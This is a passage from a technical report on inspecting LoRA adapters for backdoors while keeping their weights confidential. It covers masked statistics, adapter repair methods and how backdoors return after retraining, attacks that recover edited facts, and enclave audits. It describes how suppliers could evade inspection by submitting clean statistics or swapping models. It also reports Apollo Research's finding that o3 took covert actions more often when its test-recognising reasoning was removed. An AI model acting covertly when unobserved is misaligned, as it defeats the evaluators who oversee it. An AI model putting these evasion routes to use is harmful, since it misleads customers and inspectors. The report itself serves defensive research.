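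Masking would affect other detectors differently. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* calculates the size of each update, two measures of how evenly its strength is spread, and the size of B relative to A. Masking the two thin matrices separately would preserve all of these. Z-PEFT calculates its statistics for each attention head, so the owner's masks would have to mix numbers only within a head.

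An owner could also preserve kurtosis by shuffling the rows and columns of ΔW in a secret order. A shuffle is also an orthogonal mask, and it moves the entries without changing their values, so all 20 numbers stay the same. However, it hides much less than a rotation, because the inspector sees every entry and might work out the order by comparing rows with those of other adapters for the same base model.

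### How well a mask keeps the secret

Chai and colleagues prove that infinitely many original matrices could produce the same masked matrix. They also tried to undo the masks with a statistical attack based on a guess about the kind of data underneath. To save time, they build each mask from smaller blocks. With blocks of 10, the attack's reconstructions of handwritten digits had a correlation of up to 0.32 with the originals, compared with 0.13 for random values. With blocks of 1,000, the attack did no better than random. A mask that respects attention heads would have blocks of only 128 in Llama-3.2-3B, so its safety margin would be smaller than with blocks of 1,000.

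If Q and R are completely random rather than built from blocks, the masked update reveals only its singular values, because anyone who knew those values could choose random masks and produce an equally likely matrix. The owner might as well send just the singular values. For one layer, these are 64 numbers, or 2,048 bits, and the inspector can calculate the four surviving statistics from them. The masked file's main practical advantage is that a scanner designed for adapter files can read it without modification.

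The owner also needs new masks for every matrix in every version. If two versions share masks, the inspector can subtract one masked update from the other and obtain the singular values of the change between them.

### Numbers from the wrong adapter

If the file stays secret, the inspector cannot tell which file the numbers came from. Chai and colleagues assume that every party follows the agreed procedure, even if some are curious about the others' data. A supplier that has planted a backdoor has no reason to follow it. It could train a clean version of the adapter, send the statistics or the masked file for that version, and deliver the poisoned one.

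Even accurate numbers do not determine what an adapter does. Putterman and colleagues point out that reversing the sign of one of the two thin matrices leaves the singular values unchanged but can ruin the fine-tuned model. Kurtosis does not change either, so the detector would give the original and altered adapters the same score.

Substitution matters less when the owner is honest and worries that someone else has poisoned its training data, because such an owner has no reason to send false numbers. It also matters less when the customer eventually receives the file and can recalculate the statistics. This check would expose a simple swap, though an attacker could try to build a poisoned adapter whose statistics match the clean one's.

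The check is much harder if the supplier keeps the adapter and sells access to it. *API-TAIL* (2026) tests for a commercial version of this problem, in which a service advertises one model and secretly runs a cheaper one. The test needs only text from the service, but the auditor must have the advertised model's weights to run that model locally and calculate how likely the text would be. An inspector who accepted 20 numbers instead of the file cannot run this test. Even with the weights, the test is difficult because an honest service may run the model with different settings from the auditor's.

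*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) does not need the weights because it compares the suspect service with a trusted one that runs the advertised model. For a private adapter, the only service available for comparison would usually come from the supplier, whose honesty is in question.

Both studies also consider services that swap the model on only some requests. *API-TAIL* treats swapping a small fraction of requests as the difficult case, because the provider still saves money while most answers come from the genuine model. A supplier with a backdoored adapter could be more selective and use it only for the customer it wants to attack.

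In O'Hare's system, a neutral body prevents substitution by refusing to accept weights. The company chooses from a menu and the neutral body calculates the change to the model, so the change cannot differ from what the company declared. O'Hare had found in a pilot experiment that unrestricted weight edits could hide at least thousands of bits of extra information. The neutral body can calculate the edit because a few declared values determine all of it. An inspector cannot rebuild an adapter from twenty statistics, so they need another way to link the statistics to the adapter file. A commitment could fix which file the owner means, and attestation could show which program calculated the statistics. The customer would still need evidence that the deployed service runs that same file.

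## Modifying a submitted adapter without its training data

Some detectors need only 20 numbers from the owner, but that is too little information to repair an adapter. To remove a behaviour, an inspector has to change the weights that produce it and check that the adapter still does its job. Most methods therefore require a working adapter, and the inspector returns a modified one. This is the first arrangement in the earlier table, the one that exposes the most. It also lets anyone who keeps both versions subtract one from the other and study what the repair removed.

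### What the two versions reveal together

The original file already contained the removed information, but comparing it with the modified version shows where to look. *Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (2024) made this point about models whose owners had deleted training records. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, turned it into a practical attack on model editing, which changes a stored fact without retraining the model.

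Suppose a company asks an editor to remove a client's phone number. Common editing methods build the update from key vectors, the internal numbers that the model computes when it reads the client's name. One of them, MEMIT, uses

$$\Delta W = RK^{\top}(C + KK^{\top})^{-1},$$

where K holds one key vector for each edited name, R holds the desired changes in the layer's output, and C contains statistics that anyone can estimate from public text. Multiplying ΔW by C gives a matrix whose rows are all combinations of the key vectors. The rank of the update shows how many names the editor changed. The attacker then computes a key vector for every name on a list of candidates and picks the ones that fit best.

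On an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the attack identified over 99% of the edited names. Editing makes a model assign very high probability to its new answer, so the attack finds the changed fact by comparing the original and edited models' confidence on a list of candidate questions. The attacker can then get the deleted answer from the original model. The correct name and question must be among the candidates, so the attack suits someone who knows a company's clients and wants to learn which of them asked for a deletion.

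That person could also be a customer who received the first version and later gets the repaired one. Sun and colleagues propose adding decoy names to the edit. Deleting the original also helps, but *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) reports that one kind of edit leaves traces in the edited weights themselves, which help identify the layer and the type of fact that changed.

These experiments edited facts in full models. Removing a backdoor or policy from an adapter is a different kind of edit, but the subtraction works the same way. An inspector could score the removed directions against the vocabulary, much as Bulut's weight page does, and perhaps identify some of the words involved.

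### Removing a concept that the owner names

For some repairs, the owner also has to say what to remove. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAShield*, describe a method for people who share adapters for image generators. Someone who publishes an adapter trained on their own portraits may not want strangers to make nude or violent pictures with it. The owner uploads the adapter to a sharing platform and names the unwanted concept, and the platform edits the adapter before publishing it. The platform never sees the portraits. It works from text alone:

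1. A language model writes five synonyms and five antonyms of the concept. If there is no suitable antonym, the platform uses an empty text.
2. The image generator's text encoder turns each term into an embedding, the list of numbers through which a prompt influences the picture.
3. In the layers that link the prompt to the picture, the platform adjusts the adapter so that an unwanted term has the effect that its antonym had before.
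4. Before each adjustment, the platform shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would most weaken the edit. An edit that withstands the shift should also work for terms close to those on the list.
5. After ten adjustments, the platform uses the SVD to reduce the result to the adapter's original rank and splits it into a new B and A.

Leaving out the shift in step 4, the platform looks for the edited update $\Delta\hat W$ that minimises

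$$\lVert (W+\alpha\Delta\hat W)c_t-(W+\alpha\Delta W)c\rVert^2+\eta\,\lVert\Delta\hat W-\Delta W\rVert^2,$$

where W is the base model's matrix, $c_t$ is the embedding of the unwanted term and c that of the antonym. The first part redirects the unwanted term. The second keeps the edited update close to the original, and η sets how much that counts. Because text passes through part of the model, LoRAShield is data-free but not weight-only.

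An edit takes about 14 seconds and 0.23 GB of graphics memory. Chen and colleagues removed nudity from two style adapters on three base models and checked the pictures with an automatic detector. The detector's scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.74 before the edit and from 0.02 to 0.13 afterwards. Combining an edited adapter with another that reduces clothing raised the score only from 0.02 to 0.08. The more elaborate steps may matter less than the basic one. In a test on one adapter, the score was 0.02 with neither the synonyms and antonyms nor the shift in step 4, and 0.00 with both.

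Ordinary pictures lost little quality. Scores for how well the pictures matched their prompts were between 25 and 36 points before the edit and never fell by more than 0.6. In 9 of 12 tests, the edit changed the overall set of pictures less than changing the random seeds did. The three exceptions all involved an adapter for pictures of cats.

The request itself can disclose confidential information. A company that asks an inspector to remove every mention of an unreleased product reveals the product's existence to the inspector, whereas a request to remove nudity reveals nothing confidential.

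LoRAShield's threat model also assumes a trusted platform. Attackers can download the edited adapter and run it however they like, but they never obtain the unedited one. This assumption is reasonable for a site that publishes other people's adapters. In a confidential inspection, however, the owner worries about the party holding the unedited file, and a leak of that file would make the edit worthless. Chen and colleagues tested the edit against hostile prompts and combinations with other adapters, but not against further fine-tuning, which they expect would spoil the adapter's normal use. They also acknowledge that a well-equipped attacker could train a new adapter on images made with the protected one.

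### Removing a backdoor that nobody can name

A customer who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know what it does. Subspace projection is meant to remove the backdoor without that knowledge. It deletes the direction in which the adapter's output changes most when a phrase is added to a prompt. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) tested the method on language models with up to seven billion weights.

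Everything the adapter adds to a layer's output is a combination of the columns of B. The inspector runs 12 ordinary instructions through the model, with and without each of six short suffixes, and records how the adapter's contribution differs in the 72 comparisons. An SVD of those differences gives the direction u, of length one, that accounts for most of the variation. The edit is

$$B' = (I - uu^{\top})B.$$

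I is the identity matrix, which leaves B as it is, and $uu^{\top}B$ is the part of B that writes along u. In a small example,

$$u=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\2&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad B'=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The edited adapter can no longer change the first output, whatever A passes to it. The inspector repeats the calculation for every matrix the adapter changes, because using a single direction across matrices removed much less of the backdoor.

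The method is data-free, since the 12 instructions need not come from the owner, but it is not weight-only because it has to run the model. The suffixes need not include the trigger, and polite phrases such as "thank you" worked in the main tests. Fu and Gao explain that B amplifies whatever reaches its strongest component, so very different suffixes lead to nearly the same u.

In the main test, the backdoor made a small Qwen model write a command that would download and run an attacker's program. On 240 prompts with varied suffixes, the attack succeeded 60.4% of the time before the edit and never afterwards. On 1,000 new prompts, the success rate fell from 70.3% to zero. The edit took less than five seconds.

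Five of the six other model configurations gave the same result. In the sixth, Spark-X2.6-4B, the exact trigger still worked every time. That backdoor occupied all eight of the adapter's components, and Fu and Gao had to reduce the whole adapter to 30% of its strength to stop it. An attacker who spreads a backdoor to evade a spectral detector may therefore make it harder to remove. A trigger based on sentence structure also still worked 54% of the time after a repair that used only polite phrases.

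The edit also damages clean adapters, because they have a strongest component too. Fu and Gao applied it to a harmless adapter that had learned to give short answers, and the average answer grew from 56 to 119 characters, most of the way back to the base model's 141. They recommend testing an adapter's behaviour first instead of editing every upload. When backdoors are rare, most warnings from a weight scan are false, so an inspector who edited every flagged adapter would mostly damage clean ones.

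### Repairs that use only the weights

An inspector can also remove B's strongest component without running any instructions. This stopped the attack in Fu and Gao's main test as well, but it changed 36% of B by size, compared with 19% for subspace projection. The edited model was also worse at predicting ordinary reference answers.

*CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more selective weight-only repair. It compares versions of the base model from before and after its developer trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and treats the main directions of the difference as safe. Let $P_L$ be the projection onto the safe output directions and $P_R$ the projection onto the safe input directions. These projections split the adapter's update $\Delta W$ into four parts: one that is safe on both sides ($P_L\Delta WP_R$), two that are safe on one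 side only, and one that is safe on neither.

The method keeps the first part whole and multiplies each of the others by

$$\gamma_b = \frac{1}{1+E_b/E_{\text{ref}}},$$

where $E_b$ is the squared size of that part, and $E_{\text{ref}}$ is the squared size of the safe part plus 5% of the total over all four. If $E_b$ equals $E_{\text{ref}}$, the part shrinks by half; if it is nine times as large, the part shrinks to a tenth. An SVD then returns the result to the adapter's original rank.

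To test this, Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained an adapter for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 19,000 harmless examples and 1,000 unsafe ones. The adapter raised the model's compliance with harmful requests from 2.7% to 60.6%, and the repair lowered it to 1.7%. Training had also raised the score for following detailed instructions from 73.6% to 83.0%, but the repair lowered it to 79.2%. On a Gemma model, the repaired adapter scored slightly higher than the original.

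These adapters openly complied with harmful requests, so the experiment does not show that the method removes a backdoor with a secret trigger. The formula also shrinks any behavior that lies mostly outside the safe directions, whether it is an unsafe habit or a private business rule, so an owner should test its own rules after such a repair.

### Behaviour that returns after a repair

A repaired adapter may still contain much of the backdoor. When Fu and Gao briefly retrained repaired adapters to restore the backdoor behaviour, it returned in most of them almost at once. They also tested *LoRA-Patch* (2026), a repair based on the finding that backdoored adapters shifted a model's internal representation of refusal more than a clean adapter did. The percentages below are attack success rates for the small Qwen model.

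| Starting point | Before retraining | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction removed from B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| One direction removed on both the input and output sides | 0% | 92% to 97% | 100% |
| LoRA-Patch | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Six directions removed from both A and B | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Six directions removed, harmless ones added | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Clean base model with no adapter | 0% | 0% | 100% |

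The clean base model also learned the backdoor in the second round, so an attacker who can retrain a model does not need a badly repaired adapter. The leftover weights mainly let the attacker restore the backdoor faster. Removing one direction left the adapter's response to the trigger at 58% of its original size. Removing six left it at 16% and prevented the quick return, but also removed about two-thirds of B. In the most resistant version, Fu and Gao replaced the removed directions with ones from a harmless reference adapter. Its second-round rate was 25% on 12 prompts but 43% in a larger test.

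The retraining was deliberate, so the results do not mean that a repaired adapter will relapse in ordinary use. They matter more if the customer plans to keep training the adapter on data that an attacker could influence.

They also matter to an owner who is considering editing a private rule out of an adapter before sending it for inspection. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, studied methods meant to make models forget. After retraining on some of the removed facts, models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on other removed facts, which they could not have guessed from the first set. Those facts came from the models' original training, and Deeb and Roger suggest that removal may look more durable when the facts come from later fine-tuning, as an adapter's rules do. Still, an owner shouldn't assume that a rule is gone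 because the model has stopped following it.

### Repair without access to the weights

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show that a defender can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without seeing the weights, even one of the undetectable backdoors described earlier. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes undetected germs and does no harm if there are none.

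They illustrate the idea with a program P that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number r, uses P to compute x + r and y − r, and then uses P again to add the two results. The r cancels out. Because each call has random inputs, an error at the particular pair (x, y) no longer determines the result. The chance that at least one of the three calls is wrong is at most 45%, so the process gives the correct answer more than half the time. Repeating it and taking the most common answer makes a wrong final answer very unlikely.

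Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same idea to models that predict a number, when the correct answers follow a nearly linear rule. To estimate the answer for a given input, the defender runs the model on two random inputs that lie on a straight line with it, and extends the line through the two outputs. The defender repeats this with other lines and takes the median of the estimates. This avoids running the model on the original input, where an attacker may have tampered with the output. Each random input, taken alone, is equally likely to fall anywhere in the allowed range, so an attacker could not corrupt the outputs for many of them without making the model visibly inaccurate.

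The method needs only queries, and their number doesn't grow with the number of input variables, n. But it magnifies small errors. To guarantee an answer within δ of the ideal one, the basic version needs a model accurate to within δ/(20n) on almost all inputs. With 100 variables, the model's error must be 2,000 times smaller than δ. A similar method works for polynomials, with more points on each line.

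For some yes-or-no problems, including those that a shallow decision tree can solve, the inspector can build an entire clean model. It queries the suspect model to find which combinations of inputs matter, then uses its own labelled examples to estimate how much each combination matters. This would remove the backdoor but give the owner little commercial protection, because the inspector would have a replacement for the product without receiving the weights.

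The proofs assume that the correct answers follow one of these simple patterns and that the defender knows how the inputs are distributed. Neither assumption is realistic for a language model that writes code or answers customers. Goldwasser and colleagues present their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could eventually work on real models, so for now an owner cannot rely on them to avoid handing over an adapter.

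### Changes that nobody requested

An owner who gets a repaired adapter back is in much the same position as a customer who receives a model from a supplier. *A Useful Weight Repair Can Carry a Second Behaviour* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) shows, in a harmless demonstration, that a repair can deliver the improvement its recipient asked for and also add a behaviour nobody requested. The benchmark for the improvement did not reveal the added behaviour. The location of the changes did not reveal it either, because the altered repair changed only weights that the honest repair had also changed. An owner therefore cannot judge a repair only by how few weights it changes and how much it improves the requested score.

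The demonstration involved one model and one repair, and it does not show how common such additions are or how hard they would be to detect. Mendoza-Smith concludes that using weight repairs safely will require ways to audit them. The owner can compare the repaired version with the original, which a customer often doesn't have, but a comparison on ordinary prompts could miss a behaviour with a rare trigger.

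A repair made in good faith can also make the attack worse. When Fu and Gao applied subspace projection only to the early layers, the attack's success rate rose from 60.4% to 70.8%, and the rate of malicious responses to clean prompts rose from 8.3% to 66.7%. The researchers suggest that the edit disrupted the model's normal instruction-following and made it more likely to reproduce the memorised attack.

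### Edits that the owner applies

The inspector can send the owner a list of changes instead of a new adapter. The owner can then apply the changes to its own copy, test the result, and undo them if necessary. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes a related arrangement, in which a vendor improves a released model without distributing the safer model it learned from. The vendor sends a small matrix of numbers that the user's system places before each prompt. The released model's weights stay the same.

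Some weight edits are small enough for a person to read. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) trained small networks to decide which radiotherapy planning requests need a physicist's attention. They planted flaws in 18 of them and gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights and the written rules, but no data and no way to run code. The model found the flaw in 16 networks and repaired all 16, changing a median of three weights. Fourteen of the repairs broke no previously correct decision among about 420,000 test requests.

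The failures show why the owner should test an edit before using it. The model reported a flaw in one healthy network, and its edit made 2,018 correct decisions wrong. Some of the successful repairs used such large weights that they failed in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for running networks quickly. Most of the networks that failed this way sent every request to automated planning, including those that needed a physicist. Nusrat and Nusrat could use written rules to find the right decision for every test request, whereas the owner of a language model adapter can check only a sample of its possible answers. The networks were also tiny, with 433 to 4,801 weights.

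Receiving only the changes protects an owner from unrequested edits better than it keeps the file private, because the editor in this study still read every weight. To keep the file private, the owner would have to run the repair, which is practical for most of the methods above. LoRAShield needs 14 seconds and a list of words, and subspace projection needs 12 instructions and a few seconds. CSULoRA needs only the adapter and the two versions of the base model.

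The formula suggests an untested compromise for an owner who wants an outside inspector to choose the projection direction. The owner could run the instructions and send only the 72 recorded differences for each matrix. The inspector would return u, and the owner would calculate B′. For a matrix with 896 outputs and an adapter of rank 8, u has 896 numbers, while a new B would have 7,168. The owner can also check that u is a combination of the columns of B. If it is, the edit can weaken or remove output patterns that the adapter already has, but it cannot introduce a new one. Removing the wrong pattern could still do harm, as the early-layer experiment showed. Sending the differences would also reveal the adapter's output directions, which can give away the subject of its training data.

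As with the 20 numbers, a customer would still need evidence that the owner delivered the repaired version and not the original.

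## Running the inspection inside sealed hardware

An owner can keep an adapter on its own servers and let the inspector send prompts through an interface. This needs no special hardware, and the inspector never holds the file, although someone who collects enough answers can train an imitation on them. Prompting can also catch backdoors. Bulut's output test flagged most of the backdoored LoRA adapters. But many evaluators argue that prompts alone miss too much.

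### What prompts alone can miss

Suppose that a hidden behaviour appears on a share ε of ordinary prompts. The chance that n randomly chosen prompts all miss it is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If one prompt in 10,000 triggers the behaviour, an inspector who sends 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of missing it. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 30,000 prompts. If the trigger is a secret string that no ordinary customer would type, the fraction of ordinary prompts that trigger the behaviour is practically zero.

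*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) analyses how this changes when the inspector has a probe, a program that reads the model's internals and gives a yes-or-no answer about the hidden condition. The rarity of the trigger then matters less than the probe's quality,

$$\gamma = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1,$$

where sensitivity is the share of real cases it catches and specificity the share of harmless cases it clears. A probe that catches 80% and clears 95% scores 0.75, and a coin toss scores 0. The analysis assumes a probe that beats guessing, which an inspector facing an unknown backdoor may not have.

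A capable model can also pass a test because it recognises that it is being tested. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), by Apollo Research and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), gives this as a reason for evaluators to have wider access. In a project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing the passages where o3 considered that it might be in a test raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Evaluators with ordinary access could not run this experiment because they cannot edit a model's reasoning.

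Reading a model's written reasoning may not be enough either. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, which found signs of test recognition in the model's activations 6.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% in its written reasoning. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to have the raw reasoning, the activations, the ability to fine-tune the model, and versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer can suppress a model's recognition of tests, it should let outside evaluators do so too.

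The o3 experiment is good evidence that recognising a test can change the result, but it doesn't show how often evaluators have missed something important for this reason. Apollo Research and AVERI would also benefit from the access they recommend. The argument concerns large models that reason about their circumstances. A small backdoored adapter can behave differently under inspection without that ability, because its trigger separates the attacker's inputs from the inspector's.

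*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a solid academic consensus that deeper access allows closer scrutiny and that secure infrastructure can make such access possible. It also notes that the infrastructure organisations have built falls short of what is possible.

### How an enclave inspection works

An enclave lets the inspector's program read the weights while keeping them hidden from the inspector. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) explains how the hardware does this. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so the machine's operator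 sees only scrambled data.

The chip also calculates a hash of the software in the enclave. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of a file changes. The chip signs the hash to produce the attestation, which outsiders can use to check which program is running before they send any data.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, turn these functions into an inspection protocol:

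1. The inspector agrees on the audit code and test data with a regulator.
2. An enclave starts from a published software image and creates a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt data with the public key, but only the enclave holds the private key that unlocks it.
3. The chip signs an attestation that covers the software and the public key.
4. The owner checks the signature, compares the hash with the expected one, and encrypts the model so that only this enclave can open it. The inspector does the same with the audit code and data.
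5. The enclave decrypts everything and runs the audit code in a sandbox, a restricted environment that keeps the code from interfering with the rest of the enclave. The code produces a single combined result, R.
6. The enclave publishes R with a second signed statement and shuts down.

In simplified form, the second statement is

$$\text{Sign}_{\text{chip}}\bigl(H(M),\ H(S),\ R,\ P\bigr),$$

where H(M) is the hash of the model, H(S) is the hash of the audit code and data, and P identifies the enclave's software. It links the result to one particular file. An owner that sends summary numbers from its own computer cannot offer this evidence.

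After the inspection, the protocol lets a customer use the model through another enclave, which hashes the loaded model and stops if the hash differs from that of the audited model. Each answer comes with a signed statement naming the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. This prevents a supplier from having one model inspected and serving another, but only if the supplier runs its service in an enclave and someone checks the signatures.

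### What it costs

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on ordinary processors. They used a version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights, compressed to four bits per weight to save memory, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. For comparison, they ran the same compressed model without an enclave and a 16-bit version on a graphics processor (GPU).

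| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Correct multiple-choice answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The enclave slowed the model by about 10%, but it doubled the price because it needed a larger machine. Most of the gap with the GPU comes from running a language model on an ordinary processor. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure is for the four-core machine without an enclave. By the prices in the table, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. Accuracy was lower mainly because the weights were compressed and the model could read less text at once.

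GPUs with built-in memory protection remove most of this overhead. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran et al., 2024) tested Llama-2-7B on an Nvidia H100 with and without the protection, which raised the time per sample from 0.0530 to 0.0535 seconds, or about 1%. The paper also tested secure multi-party computation, in which the two sides exchange encrypted messages and do not need to trust a chip maker. That took 12.3 seconds per sample, about 230 times as long as the unprotected run, and the full test of 5,153 samples would have required almost 200,000 GB of communication.

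A weight-only scan takes far less computation than any of these tests because it generates no text. With the QR shortcut, even the slow processors in the Nitro prototype should scan an 18 MB adapter quickly.

### The double-blind evaluation of Gemini

The first trials used no confidential models or data. In 2024, the UK AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tested GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a public biology dataset. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), the trial showed that each side could approve or refuse every computation. Once the model and data were in the enclave, the evaluation took less than two hours.

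In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test in which both the evaluator and the developer had real secrets to protect. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain that the main purpose was to keep test questions out of a model's training. A developer that sees the questions may train on them, even by accident, which makes its model's later scores less meaningful. Previously, either the evaluator had to reveal its prompts or the developer had to hand over its weights.

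AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI used unpublished prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The institute then used its own private prompts to see whether the model would produce content considered harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses. AVERI decrypted the responses to its own prompts and graded them.

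Trask and colleagues ran the evaluation on a single H100 in Google's cloud. OpenMined's software, PySyft, runs code only after both the owner and the evaluator have approved it. Either can redact part of its code if the enclave can confirm that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list. These functions can't send data out of the enclave.

The pilot did not fully meet that condition. Gemini relies on some of Google's proprietary code, and replacing that code with public components would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI accepted the arrangement knowing that it could not inspect everything. Google also owned the cloud and verified the attestations, so the evaluators still had to trust Google considerably. Because Google's weights never left its cloud, the pilot was a better test of hiding prompts from a developer than of protecting a small supplier's weights on someone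 else's machines.

Trask and colleagues report that the two organisations completed their evaluations, but give neither Gemini's scores nor the running time. Their estimate of less than 5% extra computation comes from earlier work by Nvidia. They consider legal agreements and code review, rather than computation, the main bottleneck. Weight scanning may have an advantage here, because experts could review a scanner once and use it on thousands of adapters.

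The evaluators tested the model's behaviour by sending it prompts. They did not analyse its weights for backdoors, and nobody repaired the model. The pilot is evidence that companies will put valuable weights and secret tests into the same enclave, but it is not evidence that weight-only screening works there.

### When the inspector needs to see inside the model

An inspector who wants activations or other internal signals creates a harder problem, since these signals can reveal the weights. Suppose that the inspector can record the numbers that enter and leave a weight matrix W with k inputs. If k independent inputs form the columns of X and the matching outputs form the columns of Y, then

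$$Y = WX \quad\text{and therefore}\quad W = YX^{-1}.$$

Each query matrix in Llama-3.2-3B takes a vector of 3,072 numbers as input, and every token the model processes produces one input vector and one output vector. Recordings of these vectors from several pages of text could in principle be enough to calculate a whole matrix. Rounding would make the result less precise, but an enclave that exported full recordings would still give the owner little protection.

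*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates the risks of different kinds of access. The report, for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It covers only closed frontier models, and its ratings are indicative.

| Access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Accidental exposure |
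|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts | Medium | Not applicable | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Not applicable | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | Medium |

They consider the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous overall, and a repair requires that ability. Their example of accidental exposure is Meta's LLaMA, whose full weights appeared on a public file-sharing network soon after Meta gave the model to approved outside researchers in 2023. To prevent theft, they recommend controls including enclaves and environments from which users cannot export files.

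Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has designed an enclave system that lets evaluators record activations, alter them and calculate how the output depends on the input. The system restricts and monitors what leaves the enclave. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report a test of the recording function, run on eight GPUs with GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights. They work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave platform.

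Memory protection made the model 33% to 38% slower while the recording tool was running, compared with the usual 5% to 7%. A GPU normally saves its instructions for producing a token and replays them with a single command. The recording tool has to copy out the activations at each layer, so it turns this shortcut off. The main processor must then send many separate commands over an encrypted link, and each adds a small delay.

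Those percentages leave out the slowdown from turning off the shortcut. In the detailed timings, turning it off raised the running time from 0.445 to 1.589 seconds, even without memory protection. With the tool and the protection both on, the run took 2.168 seconds, nearly five times the original. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect a better-designed tool to avoid some of this slowdown by turning off the shortcut only for the layers it records. Their test measured speed, but not how much of the model an evaluator could reconstruct from the exported signals.

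*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a similar "glass-box" design. Evaluators would use a standard interface that gives them analytical signals but not the weights, and a controlled exit would limit how much information they could take away. According to the paper, the underlying hardware is ready for use, but the interface still needs to be built and tested.

A limit on the size of each result would make theft very slow. If a dishonest inspector hid part of a rank-16 adapter for Llama-3.2-3B in each 64-bit "score", copying the whole adapter would take around 2.3 million runs. But the limit cannot protect facts that fit in one bit, so the owner also has to control what the program can test for.

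### What the owner still has to trust

Using an enclave means trusting the chip maker and the software instead of the inspector. If a chip's secrets leak, or the chip maker mishandles its certification keys, an attacker could pass off an ordinary machine as a genuine enclave. The chip maker also keeps the lowest layers of the chip's software secret, so outsiders can't fully check them.

For the remaining software, outsiders need to rebuild the program from its source code and get the same hash. Otherwise, they can confirm that the enclave is running some fixed program but not which one. The Gemini pilot fell short here too, because outsiders could not independently reproduce the individual builds of Google's enclave operating system. Someone also has to read the source code, because a genuine attestation does not show whether the program leaks the weights.

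Researchers have repeatedly bypassed the isolation of commercial enclaves, for example by observing indirect traces of a computation or interfering with the machine's memory. Attestations identify the software version, so an owner can refuse a machine with a known flaw, but this does not protect against unpublished flaws.

Schnabl and colleagues point out that running the same inspection on chips from several makers makes the result more credible, because a customer can choose which maker to trust, but also makes the weights less secure, because one broken enclave is enough to leak them. A single platform is therefore the better choice for an owner who mainly fears theft.

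### What a sealed weight scan would reveal

None of these studies ran a weight-only backdoor detector in an enclave, but with the spectral detector, the enclave could calculate the 20 statistics from the real file, discard them and release only a pass or fail to the inspector. The enclave would not need the base model's weights. The owner would lose no accuracy to masking or rounding, and the inspector would know that the statistics came from the file named in the signed statement.

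| What the inspector receives | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail | One bit about the weights |
| Hash of the adapter | Nothing readable, but anyone who later obtains a copy can confirm the match |
| Length of the encrypted file | A clue to the rank and the number of adapted matrices |
| Name of the base model | Which calibration the detector needs |
| Date of the scan | How often the owner releases a new version |

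The owner can hide the file's length by padding it to a standard size. If the inspector wants a probability instead of a pass or fail, rounding it to a whole percentage limits the message to less than seven bits.

Sealed scanning also lets the inspector keep part of the detector secret, which a scanner at the owner's site does not. The program that calculates the statistics could be public, while the inspector encrypts the 20 coefficients and the threshold so that only the enclave can read them. A dishonest supplier could then not test a poisoned adapter on its own copy of the detector. It could still submit slightly different versions until one passed, so the inspector should limit the number of attempts.

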